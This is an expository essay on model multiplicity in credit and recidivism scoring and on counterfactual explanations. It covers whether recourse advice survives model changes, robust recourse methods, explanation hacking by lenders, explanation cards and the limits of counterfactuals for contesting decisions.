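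More recent work suggests that disagreement can be milder than the early figures imply. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built simple scoring models from about 17,500 releases and found that many models with similar accuracy but different weights did not necessarily disagree severely about individuals. One likely reason is that they allowed only models in which signs of rehabilitation never raise a prisoner's predicted risk, which excludes many odd models. They also used a less strict measure, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about a person. If one model in ten gives a different prediction, that person counts as affected under the ambiguity measure, but two different models chosen from the ten still agree 80% of the time.

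Multiplicity affects some people more than others. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found it most often among people with unusual features who are close to the decision boundary. In their rearrest data, ambiguity was 98% for Hispanic people, 49% for white people and 39% for Black people. Marx and colleagues, predicting violent rearrest, found 73% for Black people and 37% for white people, so which group is worse off depends on the task and the measure. According to Ganesh and Watson-Daniels, the people whose predictions vary across the Rashomon set are often those whose predictions change when a company retrains its model on new data.

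### What the choice of model makes possible

Black and colleagues see multiplicity as an opportunity for developers, who can pursue other goals without giving up accuracy. A lender could pick the model that is easiest to understand, one that treats groups more equally, or one that relies on features people can change. Variety among lenders also helps applicants. If every lender used Model A, they would all reject this applicant, but a lender using Model C would approve her.

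The freedom to choose among equally accurate models also creates dangers. A developer who looks only at accuracy leaves the model's other properties to chance. Removing an objectionable feature may not change any decisions, since another model can reach the same ones without it. A developer can exploit this by searching for a model that uses only harmless-looking features but produces the same outcomes as a discriminatory one.

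Black and colleagues are most troubled that accuracy no longer justifies a decision. If the lender tells the applicant that it used the most accurate model available, she can answer that Model C was just as accurate. They discuss two views from legal scholars that would weaken this complaint. Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrariness is a problem only when it shuts someone out everywhere, as it would if all lenders used the same model. Black and colleagues accept that accuracy entitles nobody to a favourable prediction, but add that it doesn't require the lender to give anybody an unfavourable one. They conclude that the lender needs another reason for its choice, even if the applicant could try elsewhere.

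### What a decision maker can do about it

Black and colleagues recommend that developers write down in advance what they require of a model besides accuracy, and why. A lender might demand 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking data only, and similar rates of correct approval across groups. These requirements give the applicant a reason for the choice of model, but more than one model usually meets them. When Marx and colleagues added a fairness criterion to their search in the ProPublica data, 102 models still qualified.

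Ensembling combines the remaining models, for example by majority vote. Breiman suggested this, citing a study of toxic chemicals in which a combination of models was more accurate and more stable than a single one. In the running example, Models A and B outvote Model C and the lender refuses the loan. But two more models like C would have reversed the decision, so the result depends on which models the lender happened to train. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out that two small ensembles from the same training procedure can disagree about a person for this reason. Larger ensembles are more stable, but they take more computation to run, and Singh and Castillo object that ensembles are harder to interpret. Applicants also can't tell how close the vote was unless the lender reports the count.

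Black and colleagues think that majority voting suits governments, which have a special duty to be consistent. But if all private lenders took a majority vote of the same models, they would all turn away the same people. Black and colleagues suggest that each lender or employer instead pick one good model at random and use it for everyone. Drawing a new model for each decision would give this applicant a one-in-three chance of a loan. The researchers would reserve that method for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show.

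Another response is to abstain and leave disputed cases to a human. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that if a decision maker abstained whenever any good model disagreed, the share of cases left to humans would equal the ambiguity. For apnoea, doctors would have to review almost every patient.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a more selective test, which measures how clearly an ensemble favours one answer and how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly. They tried it on language models, including large ones adapted to classify rows of a table. Compared with checking a single model, using an ensemble let far fewer wrong predictions through unreviewed and sent only moderately more cases to humans. Small ensembles usually sent fewer cases to review than the full Rashomon set would have, but missed more errors. No test of this kind catches a mistake that all the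 models make with confidence. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that the human reviewer gets every case right. That may be reasonable for a specialist who can examine a patient, but a loan officer doesn't know whether an applicant will repay.

The decision maker can also give people the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo propose assigning each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models gives. Under the same policy, the lender would approve this applicant because Model C does. The policy makes more mistakes in the lenient direction because a prisoner counts as high-risk only if every model rates them high-risk. It therefore misses at least as many future reoffenders as any one of the models would. The number of extra misses stays small if the models seldom disagree, but it grows with every model added to the set that disagrees with the others. Not every decision maker can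 be this lenient. An employer with ten openings, for example, cannot hire everyone whom at least one good model rates highly.

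## Whether advice survives a change of model

Suppose the applicant accepts the refusal and acts on the lender's explanation. She works extra hours, raises her income from 40 to 50, and applies again. By then the lender has retrained on newer records and replaced Model A with the equally accurate Model B. Model B gives her 50 − 30 + 16 = 36 points, and the lender refuses her again, although the explanation was true when she received it.

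Other advice would have served her better. Both models approve at 40 points.

| Change | Score under Model A | Score under Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | 40 | 36 |
| Income +14 | 44 | 40 |
| Debt −10 | 40 | 41 |
| Years +2 | 40 | 42 |

If she relies on income alone, she needs 4,000 more in income to satisfy both models than to satisfy Model A. If she instead pays off debt or stays in her job, she doesn't have to do any more than Model A requires, because Model B puts more weight on both. A lender that scaled features by their ranges would have recommended the higher income as the closest change, which is the only advice that fails under Model B.

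### What a second model adds to the cost

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, call the extra effort that a new model demands the cost of negative surprise. They also prove an upper limit on what it costs, on average, to satisfy two models at once. Let f(x) and g(x) be the two models' scores, counted from the threshold so that a refused applicant has a negative score. Then

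average cost ≤ α × 8^(1−γ) × (R + Δ)^γ.

Δ is the average gap |f(x) − g(x)| among people whom at least one model refuses. R collects several terms about how often each model is wrong about the people it refuses and how far those people fall short. The constants α and γ convert a shortfall in score into a distance, and γ is 1 for linear models.

Overall accuracy does not appear directly in this formula. Two models can be equally accurate across all applicants but score the refused ones very differently, which makes recourse harder. The applicant is 10 points short under Model A and 14 under Model B, and the four-point gap is exactly the extra income she needs under Model B. The formula gives only an upper limit, and a lender would have to estimate α and γ before it could give an applicant a figure.

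Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared two kinds of advice. Sparse methods look only for the smallest change, while data-supported methods also require the changed application to be plausible. For a fixed model, data-supported advice can never require a smaller change than sparse advice, since it has fewer options. They prove that the required change is at most twice as large if the program has a perfect model of what real applications look like, and they expect a larger difference in practice.

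They tested both kinds on two credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC. They computed advice for one model and checked it under others whose accuracy was within about five percentage points. Data-supported advice survived more often in almost every comparison, but it required larger changes. Late payments may explain why it survived more often. Borrowers whom the model rightly approved had mostly paid on time, and the data-supported advice followed that pattern. One sparse method often left late payments unchanged to keep the overall change small, so its advice described someone who barely passed one model and did not otherwise look like a good borrower.

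Advice that would make an applicant resemble a good borrower did not always work after the model changed. On the HELOC dataset, advice computed for a linear model worked under a random forest less than 16% of the time, whichever method produced it.

### Guarding against many models at once

A lender could instead look for advice that works under every model in the Rashomon set. There are usually too many to check one by one, so Turbal and colleagues approximate the set with a shape that is easy to calculate with. Their method, ElliCE, starts from the weights θ̂ of the lender's best model and a matrix H that records how sharply the error rises as the weights move in each direction. It then treats all weights θ that satisfy

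½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

as good enough. These weights fill an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is long in directions where the past records barely constrain the weights and short where they constrain them tightly. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a changed application x is

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

ElliCE subtracts a safety margin from the best model's score and looks for the closest application whose reduced score still reaches the threshold. It can search all possible applications or only those in the past records. In the running example, an income of 54 scores 44 under Model A, which would be enough if the margin at that point were four points.

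Advice found this way works for every model in the ellipsoid. For linear models, Turbal and colleagues prove that there is only one closest answer, that a small error in the application changes the advice by no more than the size of the error, and that a larger ε always increases the change the advice requires. They present the single answer as a solution to the problem of multiple explanations, but a lender could get a different answer by rescaling the features.

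The guarantee also covers only the ellipsoid, which generally differs from the real Rashomon set. With neural networks, ElliCE varies only the last layer of weights, whereas retraining changes all the layers. Turbal and colleagues therefore tested the advice on models produced in other ways, including retraining from new random seeds and adversarial changes to the weights.

On credit data from the company FICO, all of ElliCE's advice for neural networks survived retraining, compared with 83% for a rival method, T:Rex. ElliCE's advice was somewhat further from the original applications, with an average distance of 3.53 against 3.12. Under adversarial changes to the model, all of ElliCE's advice still worked and none of T:Rex's did, but ElliCE's average distance rose to 5.06. On German credit data, the two methods were almost equally robust to retraining at the same distance. How much further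 an applicant must move to get robust advice therefore depends heavily on the data and on which model changes the lender wants to guard against.

In Jabbari's algorithm, ORPM, the lender supplies a list of models, which can be of different kinds, and a limit on how much the applicant can change. ORPM starts with equal weight on every model and finds the application within that limit that has the best weighted average score. It then raises the weight of the models that score this application poorly and searches again, usually for 200 rounds. For linear models, the average of the applications it finds approaches the best possible compromise, provided each search is accurate enough. The searches for neural networks have no such guarantee.

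Jabbari tested ORPM on one artificial and five real datasets, and measured how much harder recourse becomes when the same advice has to satisfy every model. The table shows the share of cases in the German credit data for which suitable advice existed within a budget of two standard deviations.

| Models | One model, on average | Every model, with separate advice for each | Every model, with the same advice |
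|---|---|---|---|
| 24 linear models | 92.5% | 64.4% | 57.2% |
| 12 decision trees | 99.5% | 94.5% | 53.4% |

Most of the loss for linear models arises because many people cannot satisfy at least one of the 24 with any change within the budget. Nearly all the trees can be satisfied individually, but they require different changes. A larger budget solves most of this. At five standard deviations, ORPM's advice satisfied all the linear models in 99.7% of cases and all the trees in 98.4%, though applicants may not be able to make such a large change.

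Advice that works under every model on a list may also fail under a model outside the list. Jabbari drew 50 more linear models from an ellipsoid like ElliCE's and required the advice to work under all of them. On Give Me Some Credit, ORPM's success rate fell from 100% on the listed models to 0% on the new ones, while ElliCE reached 99% on the new ones. On the German data, with a budget of five, ORPM reached 99% on the new models and ElliCE only 27%. ORPM did at least as well as ElliCE on four of the six datasets, so a lender would have to test both on its own data.

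Requiring advice to work across several models also burdens some groups more than others. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, with 12 decision trees and a small budget, people under 40 were 6.7 percentage points less likely than older people to have workable advice for an average single model. When one piece of advice had to satisfy all the trees, the gap was 29.5 points. A larger budget narrowed the gap in some of Jabbari's tests and widened it in others.

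### When the models cannot all be satisfied

If no practical change satisfies every model, the lender has to decide how much agreement is enough. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (Alfano, Gould and colleagues, 2025) defines counterfactuals of different strengths. For the strongest kind, all the models must give the same decision on the present application, and the counterfactual must change the decision of every model. A weaker kind also requires the same present decision from all the models, but must change the decision of at least one. The weakest kind requires only that some group of models, possibly just one model, give the same decision now and all change it under the counterfactual.

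If the lender considers only Models A and B, an income of 54 is the strongest kind of counterfactual, while an income of 50 is a weaker kind because it changes only Model A's decision. Model C already approves the applicant, so once the lender includes it, the models give different decisions on her present application. Both incomes then become the weakest kind of counterfactual, and the definitions no longer distinguish good advice from bad.

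Alfano and colleagues therefore add a version that counts the groups of models that agree on the current decision and would all change it if the applicant followed the advice. The empty group is included. An income of 50 scores 2, for the empty group and Model A alone. An income of 54 scores 4, because it also counts Model B alone and the two models together. Each further refusal that the advice overturns doubles the count. They suggest that people choose between advice that overturns more refusals and advice that is easier to follow. The count treats all models as equally important, but the applicant would care more about the models the lender is likely to use next.

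Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) let the advice influence the decision itself in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*. In their tests on neural networks, up to 70% of cases got no advice under the more obvious method, which takes a majority vote and keeps only the counterfactuals that work for every model in the majority.

Their alternative borrows from formal theories of argument. It pairs each model with its own counterfactual. Two pairs attack each other if the models give the applicant different decisions, or if one model's counterfactual fails to change the other model's decision. The lender may rank the models, for instance by accuracy, and then only the higher-ranked pair attacks the other. The program returns the largest set of pairs in which no pair attacks another and any outside pair that attacks a member is attacked by a member in return.

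Suppose the counterfactual for Model A is an income of 50 and the one for Model B is an income of 54. Both models refuse the applicant, but they cannot belong to the same set because an income of 50 would not change Model B's decision. If the lender ranks all three models equally, each model forms its own set and the sets tie. Jiang and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the majority decision, which here is refusal. If the counterfactual for Model A had been a debt of 10, Models A and B would have formed a set and outnumbered Model C.

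The majority decision can also lose. In one of their examples, three of five models give the same decision, but none of their counterfactuals works for all three. The other two models have compatible counterfactuals, so their decision is chosen. An applicant could therefore get a loan because the models that would reject her have incompatible counterfactuals, and another could be denied one for the same sort of reason. It is hard to see why this incompatibility should bear on whether either applicant will repay.

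The method always found advice that worked for the models in the winning set. Its accuracy was close to that of majority voting on two of the three datasets, but with 30 models on the credit data it was 68.2%, compared with 70.9% for majority voting. Ranking the models by accuracy raised the method's score to about 71%, but Jiang and colleagues ranked them on the same cases they used to test the method, which inflates the result.

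### A counterfactual is not a plan of action

All these methods compare applications and leave open how a person gets from one to the other. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of someone who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves if

salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000,

and this person's total is $200,000. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a salary of $100,000, or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in this population save 30% of their salary. That accounts for $22,500 of the balance and leaves $2,500 from other sources. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000 and the total reaches $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is enough, where the counterfactual asked for $25,000.

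Side effects can also undo the benefit, as a change of employer would for the applicant facing Model A. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the listed changes is generally guaranteed to produce the counterfactual only if the changed features affect no others. A person could try to keep the other features fixed, but that may be difficult or impossible. Karimi and colleagues propose causal recourse, which searches over actions instead of finished applications. For each action, the program works out the effects on the person's other features and checks whether the model would approve the result. It then recommends the successful action that takes the least effort.

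This requires a causal model of people's lives, which lenders rarely have. If the person in the example spends the whole raise, the total is only $210,000 and the lender refuses again. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) offers two methods that don't require a complete causal model. One averages over many possible causal models, and the other estimates what an action does for people similar to the applicant. Both give the applicant a probability of success rather than a guarantee.

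### Advice that changes the model

Even good causal advice can fail if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to decide whom to interview for programming jobs. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The company could advise rejected applicants to get the degree or become more active on GitHub. A degree teaches people to program, while GitHub activity is mostly a result of being a good programmer. Applicants can also fake activity with tools that submit changes every day.

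Suppose 100 applicants have busy accounts, and 80 of them are good programmers. Another 100 then follow the advice by installing such a tool, and 10 of these are good. Of the 200 people who now have busy accounts, 90, or 45%, are good programmers. If the company interviews people with at least a 50% chance of being good, its retrained model will reject the whole group, including the 80 good programmers who did not need the advice.

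König and colleagues call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the best model refitted to any mixture of original and returning applicants would still accept everyone the old model would have accepted. They prove that a method is performatively valid if knowing which advice a returning applicant followed gives no information about whether they are qualified beyond what their new features already give. Knowing that an applicant followed the GitHub advice does give a good deal of further information, because it suggests that the activity is fake.

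Causal recourse and ordinary counterfactuals both aim at the model's approval, so they may recommend whatever raises the score. For this reason, their advice often invalidated itself in the experiments. A third method, which recommends the easiest action likely to make the person truly qualified, gave advice that stayed valid across a wide range of simulated conditions. However, it also needs causal knowledge, and it can require much more of people, such as earning a degree rather than using a free tool.

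Checking advice against the Rashomon set does not solve this problem, because the models in that set all fit the old records, and the advice will have changed the records used for retraining.

### When advice is still worth giving

Recourse makes most sense when the change would help the person even if the lender refused again. Paying off 10,000 of debt saves the applicant interest, probably makes her more likely to repay a new loan, and satisfies both Model A and Model B. Staying two more years in a job also satisfies both models, but she might miss a better position elsewhere, and many people could do it without becoming better borrowers. Advice to take a long and expensive degree needs much stronger evidence than advice to pay off a credit card, because a failed attempt wastes much more time and money.

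The lender can do some of the checking before it advises an applicant. It can retrain its model several times, test the proposed change on each version, and tell her how many versions would approve her. If no change she could realistically make works reliably, it is better to tell her so than to give her the closest counterfactual.

A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if it changes models. Pawelczyk and colleagues knew of no legal framework in 2020 for cases in which a model update makes the recommended changes more demanding. The promise would move the risk of a model change from the applicant to the lender, which decides when to retrain. It would also give the lender a reason to recommend changes that make people more likely to repay, since it would have to lend to everyone who followed the advice.

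## Who chooses which true explanation is given

A lender that has to honour its advice has good reason to choose that advice carefully, but less reason to take care with an applicant who might want the refusal overturned. Suppose again that the lender's record is out of date, so that Model A counts a debt of 20,000 when the applicant owes 10,000. The lender doesn't know about this error, but it may know from experience that applicants who are told about their debts tend to dispute the records, while those who are told about their income tend to look for better-paid work. If it mentions only income, it tells the applicant the truth about Model A and probably avoids a complaint.

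### Misleading without lying

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that explanations designed to give people feasible advice have ethical downsides and can lead to what they call explanation hacking. The term recalls p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses the same data in many ways and reports only the statistically significant result. That result can be correct and still mislead, because readers never see the analyses that came out differently. A lender can likewise run several counterfactual methods, or one method with several distance measures or random seeds, and pass on whichever result suits it.

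Sullivan and Kasirzadeh hold that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding, and truth alone is not enough for that. An applicant who knows only that an income of 50,000 would have been enough has learned one way to get Model A's approval, but she still can't judge whether the refusal was right. This is a reply to the objection that the lender has done nothing wrong because the explanation it gave is as true as the ones it left out.

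To support the charge of hacking, it is enough to show that the lender left out something that would have changed what the applicant did next, and that the lender benefited from leaving it out. Showing that the lender hid the main reason for the refusal would be harder, because Model A doesn't identify one.

The lender may hide the role of features such as age without intending to. Useful advice should include only what people can change, so explanations written as advice leave those features out even if they affected the decision.

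### When the two sides want different things

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) reach a broader conclusion in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They consider post-hoc explanations of single decisions "either trivial or harmful" in an adversarial setting. A separate program computes post-hoc explanations, including counterfactuals, after a model has made its decision. These explanations can be useful in a cooperative setting, for instance when a company and a group of doctors both want skin cancer software to work well.

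This follows only if the lender has something to lose from a candid explanation, there is no single true reason that an outsider could hold the lender to, and the lender has enough freedom to find an explanation it likes. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's argument also assumes that the lender has this freedom, but their argument could be made about a well-meaning lender.

Bordt and colleagues support the claim about freedom to choose among explanations with small experiments. In the German credit data, which describe each person by 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. They then generated a varied set of counterfactuals for one typical person under a model with 76% accuracy. Fewer than half of them also worked under a second model with 74% accuracy.

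The choice of model can determine whether a certain kind of explanation exists. On a breast cancer dataset, a linear model had many counterfactuals that each changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error had none. A decision maker that wanted to avoid giving such short, pointed explanations could therefore choose the forest and defend the choice by citing its accuracy.

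SHAP, which assigns each feature a share of the score, also gives whoever produces the explanation a choice, because it compares a person with a reference group. In an artificial example with two groups, Bordt and colleagues explained the same decision about the same person twice. When they compared the person with their own group, one feature received almost all the credit. When they compared the person with everybody, almost all the credit moved to the other feature. Developers can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead.

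The recipient has little chance of noticing any of this. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on the breast cancer data and another on the same data with random diagnoses, so the second had no real pattern to learn. The SHAP explanations for the two models were hard to tell apart. A person who deals with the same adviser for years can learn whether that adviser's explanations are reliable, and the adviser has a reputation to protect, but an applicant may deal with a lender only once.

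An outside examiner could check the explanations, but Bordt and colleagues think this would be a waste of effort. Even to confirm that an explanation has anything to do with the model, the examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. With that access, she can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data she chooses. Access to the source code and training data would let her rule out tampering with the explanation program, but she still couldn't determine from it which of two reasonable explanations the lender should have given. Bordt and colleagues do not claim that submitting cases is enough to check everything that matters legally.

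The argument's weakest premise is that the lender's and applicant's interests conflict. A lender that refuses a good borrower because of an outdated record loses business, so it would want to find that mistake. It has much less reason to reveal that it penalises young applicants, or that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. So the argument applies best to complaints that could hurt the lender beyond a single loan.

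Calling the explanations redundant makes more sense for an examiner than for an applicant, who usually has only the explanation the lender gives her. If the lender happens to mention debt, she can use that to find the error in her record, but she can't assume the record is correct if the lender leaves debt out.

Bordt and colleagues expected that simple models people can read directly would be less open to manipulation, though in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested such models in adversarial settings. If the lender published Model A's formula, the applicant would not have to rely on the lender's choice of counterfactual, but she would still need to see her recorded debt to find the mistake.

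### What explanations do to appeals

Explaining a decision can make people less inclined to challenge it. In a study reported in *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource press release, November 2026), researchers at University College Dublin's Smurfit business school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 among participants who received no explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

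When participants received an explanation, their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22, and their emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust to feeling respected. In earlier experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people saw a smaller fairness gap between AI and human judges when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret.

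A lower intention to appeal is good for courts if the rulings are sound, but it harms litigants whose rulings are wrong. A general explanation of how the AI worked reduced that intention almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, although it would give a litigant less to check against the facts of the case. A decision maker that wants fewer appeals may therefore not need to reveal much.

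The study compared giving an explanation with giving none, so it does not show that a carefully selected explanation discourages more appeals than a candid one. The participants had nothing at stake, and their average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when they received an explanation. People who have lost a real case and have a lawyer to advise them might react differently.

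### Fixing the choice in advance

Scientists can guard against p-hacking by preregistering their studies, which means publishing their analysis plan before they see the data. A decision maker, such as a lender, could likewise publish its method of selecting explanations before using it on anyone. The lender could then no longer look at an applicant's case and pick the counterfactual least likely to cause trouble. Two applicants with the same features would also get the same explanation, as long as the model stayed the same.

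But a scientist who preregisters a plan doesn't know how the data will turn out. A lender already has its model and thousands of old applications, so it can try out many rules before it publishes one. It could choose the earlier rule, which scales each feature by its range and picks the closest counterfactual. Each point gained through debt or years in the job then adds twice as much distance as a point gained through income. Model A weighs the features the same way for everybody, so every refused applicant would be told about income and none about debt. The lender would be following a respectable public rule, but errors in its debt records would stay hidden from everyone it refused.

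A regulator could choose the rule instead, which would remove most of the conflict of interest. It would have to specify many details, including the distance measure, the reference data, how to break ties and the random seed. The lender would still choose the model. The regulator would also have to decide whether the explanations should mainly help people get a loan next time or help them detect discrimination. Somebody would have to check that lenders followed the rule, which again requires access to the model.

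### Giving the applicant more to go on

A lender could also give several counterfactuals at once, using a program such as DiCE. If the applicant hears that a higher income, a lower debt or more years in the job would each have been enough, she has a much better chance of noticing that the lender has the wrong figure for her debt. In an experiment by Bove and colleagues, people understood a loan decision better when they saw several counterfactuals instead of one.

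For a model with more features, a short list can still leave out a feature that matters. Suppose a person has 100 counterfactuals and ten of them involve age. Five drawn at random would miss all ten about 58% of the time, and a lender that picks the five can leave them out every time. Requiring the five to be varied helps only if the lender is not allowed to rule out changes to age first. Huang and Grote would instead let people test a limited number of changes they choose, which takes part of the choice away from the lender.

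Ranges give more information than single values about the features an explanation mentions. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues showed 252 people a series of rejected loan applications, each with a counterfactual. Half the designs gave single values, such as an applicant income of $854. The others gave ranges, such as $412 to $1,013, and the model would approve any application that fell within all the ranges.

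Participants then answered twelve questions about which change would get a loan approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature of an approved application was closest to causing a rejection. Those who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. They were also more confident, which was partly justified because more confident participants tended to score higher. Scores did not clearly differ between explanations given as a table, a sentence or a diagram.

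Many people who saw single values assumed that an application close to the one given would probably succeed, which is often wrong. Ranges reduce this guesswork. If a range extends down to the decision boundary, it also prevents a lender from quoting a target far above what the model requires without showing that less would do. However, the lender still decides which features the ranges change.

VanNostrand and colleagues tested understanding for the purpose of recourse and did not ask anyone to find a mistake. Ranges also raised trust in the algorithm, which could make people less likely to look for mistakes. The applicant with the outdated debt might benefit most from the study's panel showing the application's recorded values, which participants saw with either kind of explanation.

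Explanation Cards go further by adding instructions on how to read an explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts with the assumptions a reader is likely to make. In its example, a 32-year-old with $4,000 in the bank learns that $14,000 would have been enough for a loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year, assuming that the advice will still work when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her chances. She may also assume that similar people would get similar advice. With a complex model, any of these assumptions can be false.

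The card therefore states how far each feature can move before the advice might fail. A counterfactual is stable if it lies strictly inside a box of feature values that the model approves throughout. In the running example, an income of exactly 50 is not stable, because it lies on the decision boundary and the slightest extra debt would bring another refusal. An income of 54 is stable, because it lies in a box where income is above 52, debt is below 22 and the applicant has been in her job for at least two full years. A card with these limits would show her that changing employers could undo her progress, which the counterfactual alone did not.

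Günther and colleagues, two of whom helped make the 2022 argument against post-hoc explanations, want to shift responsibility to the provider. The provider would have to work out which conclusions are safe and state them on a card, so the applicant would no longer have to guess. The card would also show when advice works only within a tiny region. The researchers leave it to future studies to test whether people misread explanations less often with a card.

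The card does not solve the selection problem, because the lender still chooses the counterfactual and writes the text. The applicant would read on the card for an income of 54 that her debt must stay below 22,000. She owes 10,000, so nothing would prompt her to ask what debt figure the lender had on file.

A card can still reveal more than the lender might like. The sample card by Günther and colleagues contains advice to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutsche Mark. It also includes a statement that the model refuses similar applicants for the same reason if they are younger than 26.5. This suggests that the model uses age, which the savings advice alone would not have revealed. But if the model has another route to approval that doesn't depend on age, a lender could base an equally accurate card on that route.

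## Whether a counterfactual can show that a decision was wrong

Even if an honest lender gives the applicant every counterfactual she asks for, those counterfactuals are true statements about Model A, and she still has to show that the refusal was a mistake. Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help with this, mainly by pointing people to wrong data. They note that without such a hint, a person with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of entries.

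They did not work out when a challenge of this kind should succeed. Freiesleben and colleagues addressed that question in 2026 and concluded that counterfactuals give too little evidence to overturn a decision.

### Four levels of complaint

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims, whether or not those aims are good. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and its threshold here is a 50% chance of repayment. Let p(x) be the true chance of repayment among people with features x, and p̂(x) the model's estimate of it. The lender approves an applicant if p̂(x) is above the threshold, but by its own standard it should approve if p(x) is above the threshold.

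They distinguish four levels at which someone can challenge a decision, listed here from the strongest ground to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not fit the fact that the decision maker cares about | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not fit what the person's true features warrant | The lender refuses someone whose true chance of repaying is 70% |
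| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | The model would wrongly approve someone with a slightly higher income |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | The model gives a similar person an 80% chance when the true chance is 60% |

Only the top two levels concern the applicant's own decision, and an applicant can have a complaint at one level without having one at the other. An applicant with a 30% chance of repaying who would in fact have repaid has only a normative complaint, while one with a 70% chance who would have defaulted has only an epistemic complaint. Most arguments have to be about the epistemic level, because no one yet knows whether the applicant would repay.

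If the recorded features are correct, an epistemic error implies a wrong decision in a similar case, which implies a wrong estimate in a similar case. Neither implication holds in reverse. Most models are wrong about some people, so an error in a similar case does little to help the applicant contest the decision.

### What a close counterfactual proves

To spot a mistake, the applicant needs some idea of how the model should behave. One common rule of thumb, continuity, is that very similar people should get the same decision. A close counterfactual seems to break this rule. In the German credit data, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom a model refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved for 1,382. They had searched all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual, and the model was poor. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving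 everybody would have been correct in about 70%.

They then prove that if the continuity rule is correct for this pair of cases, and the counterfactual lies within some small distance ε of the applicant, the model makes a wrong decision somewhere within ε of her. The two cases deserve the same decision but the model gives them different ones, so it must be wrong about exactly one of them, which may not be the applicant's.

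The counterexample has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment is x. The threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise. The person is at x = 0.2, and the counterfactual is at x = 0.26.

| Case | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, x = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
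| Counterfactual, x = 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | approve |

This person can point to a very similar case that the model would approve and rightly insist that both deserve the same decision, but the right decision for both is a refusal. If the lender corrected the model, people at 0.26 would lose their loans and the person at 0.2 would still be refused.

The continuity rule can also fail. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two similar applicants aged 17 and 18, where only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. Any threshold creates more exceptions. In the counterexample, people at 0.49 and 0.51 deserve different decisions although they hardly differ. An applicant who scores 39.9 under Model A also has a very close counterfactual, but only because the lender had to set the threshold somewhere.

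Still, the proof narrows the error down to two known cases, which is more specific than "somewhere" suggests. The German applicant has an even better argument, since asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances. If the model is right to approve a loan of 1,382 marks, it must be wrong to refuse one of 1,344. To defend the refusal, the lender would have to say that its own model was wrong to approve the larger loan.

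### LIME and Anchors

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular kinds of explanation. LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's scores for slightly altered versions of a case. The weight on a feature indicates whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the score for cases close to this one. A person can compare the weight with a monotonicity rule, such as that a higher income should never count against an applicant.

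If the weight has the wrong sign and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong somewhere nearby, but that is only the lowest of the four levels. In the artificial example, a person at x = 0.6 has a true chance of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.8. Near this point, the estimate falls as x rises, while the true chance rises. Yet the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of this person. Monotonicity rules also have exceptions. For instance, very high incomes sometimes come from volatile self-employment.

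Anchors looks for conditions that nearly guarantee the model's decision in similar cases. If an anchor has a precision of 95%, then 95% of the similar cases that meet its conditions get the same decision. A person can compare an anchor with a reason rule, which says that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. In the German data, a small decision tree refused all 83 people in its training data who had a certain account status and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Under a rule that the researchers assumed for illustration, ten of those people had a savings status that should have guaranteed approval.

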